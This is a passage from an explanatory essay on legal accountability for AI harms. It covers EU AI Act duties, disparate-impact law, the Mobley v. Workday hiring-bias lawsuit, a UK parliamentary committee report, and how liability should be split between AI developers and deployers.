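Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. The Act doesn't list those other groups, so a provider could decide that none are relevant without trying to identify them. A regulator should ask to see how the provider reached that decision.

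Article 27 separately requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The duty applies to public authorities and to organisations that use such systems to judge people's creditworthiness or set certain insurance prices. The assessment must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

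The amendment lets deployers meet parts of this duty by referring to the data protection assessment they may already have done, which avoids duplicating work. EDRi, a network of digital rights campaigners, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows the exercise to data protection. The worry is reasonable, because an agency can thoroughly examine who may see a claimant's bank records without asking which claimants will wrongly lose their money.

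Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale. The amendment removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2027.

#### Permission to use sensitive data

The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to use specially protected data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. For example, an employer can now use such data to test a purchased hiring tool for bias instead of relying on the seller's assurances.

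The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, must be inadequate. The organisation has to protect the data, restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the storage period ends. These protections are sensible, but two of them could hinder monitoring. Deleting the data after one correction makes it harder to check whether the bias comes back. The organisation also must not give other parties access to the data, so an outside auditor might have to send in a test for the organisation to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

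Under the article, deployers and providers of systems that are not high-risk can no longer cite the law as a reason not to look for bias. It doesn't require them to look, so it is useful mainly to organisations that already wanted to.

#### Systems that the Act barely reaches

Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. The amendment put machinery, which can include robots, under a similar arrangement, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements that apply by August 2028. Older systems are also exempt from the new duties as long as their design doesn't change significantly. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a hiring tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting those duties, which gives it a reason not to fix a flawed design.

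### Discrimination without intent

Discrimination law in Britain and the United States has applied to unintended harm for decades. Under the similar doctrines of indirect discrimination in Britain and disparate impact in the United States, a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. In the classic American case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high school diploma for jobs that people without one could do well. The requirement excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make it lawful.

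Suppose hiring software passes 30% of applicants under 40 and 18% of those over 40. The older group's rate is 60% of the younger group's, below the 80% that Americans have traditionally used as a rule of thumb for suspecting discrimination. The employer then has to explain what the software measures and why the job requires it. Under American law, an employer can justify an age disparity by showing that it results from a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing the necessity required in race cases. Under British law, the test is whether the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

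Disparate-impact law suits software well because a model has no motives for a court to examine, and its developers may truthfully say they never thought about older applicants. The organisation can also explain its selection method better than a rejected applicant, who has seen only the rejection. Critics say that a difference between groups can have causes outside the employer's control, and that fear of lawsuits may push employers towards quotas. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, although individuals can still sue.

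These laws do not protect everyone who might be considered vulnerable. British equality law covers disability, age and seven other characteristics, but not poverty or loneliness. The EU ban covers a person's social or economic situation, but only when distorted behaviour leads to significant harm, so it would not apply to a wrongly rejected job application.

### The case against Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing whether discrimination law applies to a company that makes hiring software. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its hiring algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. A central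 argument is that Workday acted as the employers' agent and so shares their duty not to discriminate.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to remove claims under California law from a proposed class action, because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

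On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them up, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence the features ever scored them. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

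Workday's stronger points are that the software can't have rejected an applicant it never scored, and that employers who choose their own settings may get quite different results from the same product. Workday also notes that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not, but this shows little either way because most applications fail everywhere. It would be more useful to compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at each set of employers.

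Nobody in the case seems to have made that comparison. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained does not include ages. A company that doesn't record a characteristic can truthfully report that it has no evidence of discrimination, and the people it may have harmed cannot produce any either.

Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that if Workday wins, the 15,000 claimants would have to sue individually. Few would, since a lawyer may cost more than a single lost application is worth. A lone applicant would also struggle to prove disparate impact, which is visible only in the results of many applicants.

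Mills also describes a Connecticut law, in effect since October 1, 2026, that bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law applies whatever the California court decides about the company that sold the software.

### The argument in Britain

In September 2026 the British Parliament published the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, after an inquiry that began in July 2025. The committee concluded that the large companies developing AI have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy it. These organisations often have less power and money, and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee believes responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

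A UK parliamentary committee calls for an AI Bill that would require everyone in the supply chain to take care to prevent harm, with duties that depend on their role and the seriousness of the risk. Systems with a high risk of violating human rights would need approval before release, and a single regulator would take complaints and punish wrongdoing (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee also says that having a human in the process does not by itself make a decision meaningfully human. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations, including a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

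In evidence to UK Parliament, the government's AI minister argued that existing law on equality, data protection and human rights applies whether an organisation uses AI or an older statistical method. This is correct, and relying on existing law avoids a new one that might soon be out of date, but somebody has to enforce it. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that cover aspects of AI and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The government was due to respond to the committee by November 14, and on December 1 a group of organisations complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that it had not done so.

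For now, private contracts determine much of who is legally responsible when AI causes harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, published a statement on liability for AI under the law of England and Wales. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports the taskforce's view that contracts will remain the main way to divide the risk between companies, and that negligence is the most likely route where no contract applies. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, that liability without fault covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, and that a claimant must prove the AI caused the harm. People harmed by a chatbot or a screening tool usually had no part in negotiating those contracts and cannot see how the system works.

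### Developers or deployers

The best argument for making developers liable is that they can often prevent harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a fault in a hiring tool does £1 million of damage a year, spread evenly over 500 employers. The developer could fix it for £200,000, while each employer would have to spend £5,000 to find it and work around it. If only employers are liable, each faces £2,000 in claims and has no financial reason to spend £5,000, so the fault remains. If the developer is liable, fixing the fault saves it £800,000 in the first year. The employers could in theory jointly demand the repair, but each is a small customer and may not know that the others have the same problem. The developer is also the only party that can compare results across all 500.

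Other harms come from how an organisation uses a system. An employer may set a hiring tool's passing score so high that it rejects almost everyone with a career gap, including people who were ill or raising children. The developer may not know what the job requires or who applied, and checking every customer's settings would be expensive and intrusive. A developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might raise prices or refuse to sell to hospitals and welfare agencies. Making the organisations that use these systems liable also gives them a reason to test what they buy.

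Open-source software is a harder case, because its developers may not know who uses it and cannot recall it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that lawmakers consider how a developer releases a system when they allocate responsibility. That seems fair, since a company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor and correct it in ways that a developer who has published the model's files cannot.

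Liability should probably fall on whoever had control over the particular fault, which will sometimes be both parties. Deployers also need information they can act on. The amended AI Act partly addresses this need. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, technical access for testing, and a description of known limitations and failures. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system may not be used that way, so a cautious legal department may choose to prohibit the use rather than share the information.

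Dividing responsibility is risky for the injured person because the employer and the developer may blame each other. One solution is to let the person claim the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the bill. Claimants are likely to pursue the richer company, even if its share of the fault was small, but companies can insure against that and address it in their contracts, which a rejected applicant cannot do. Whoever is liable, the applicant still has to show that the software scored her and affected the result. Lawmakers could make that possible by requiring developers and deployers to record which applications a system assessed, the scores it gave and the outcomes, and to hand over the record when someone brings a credible claim.
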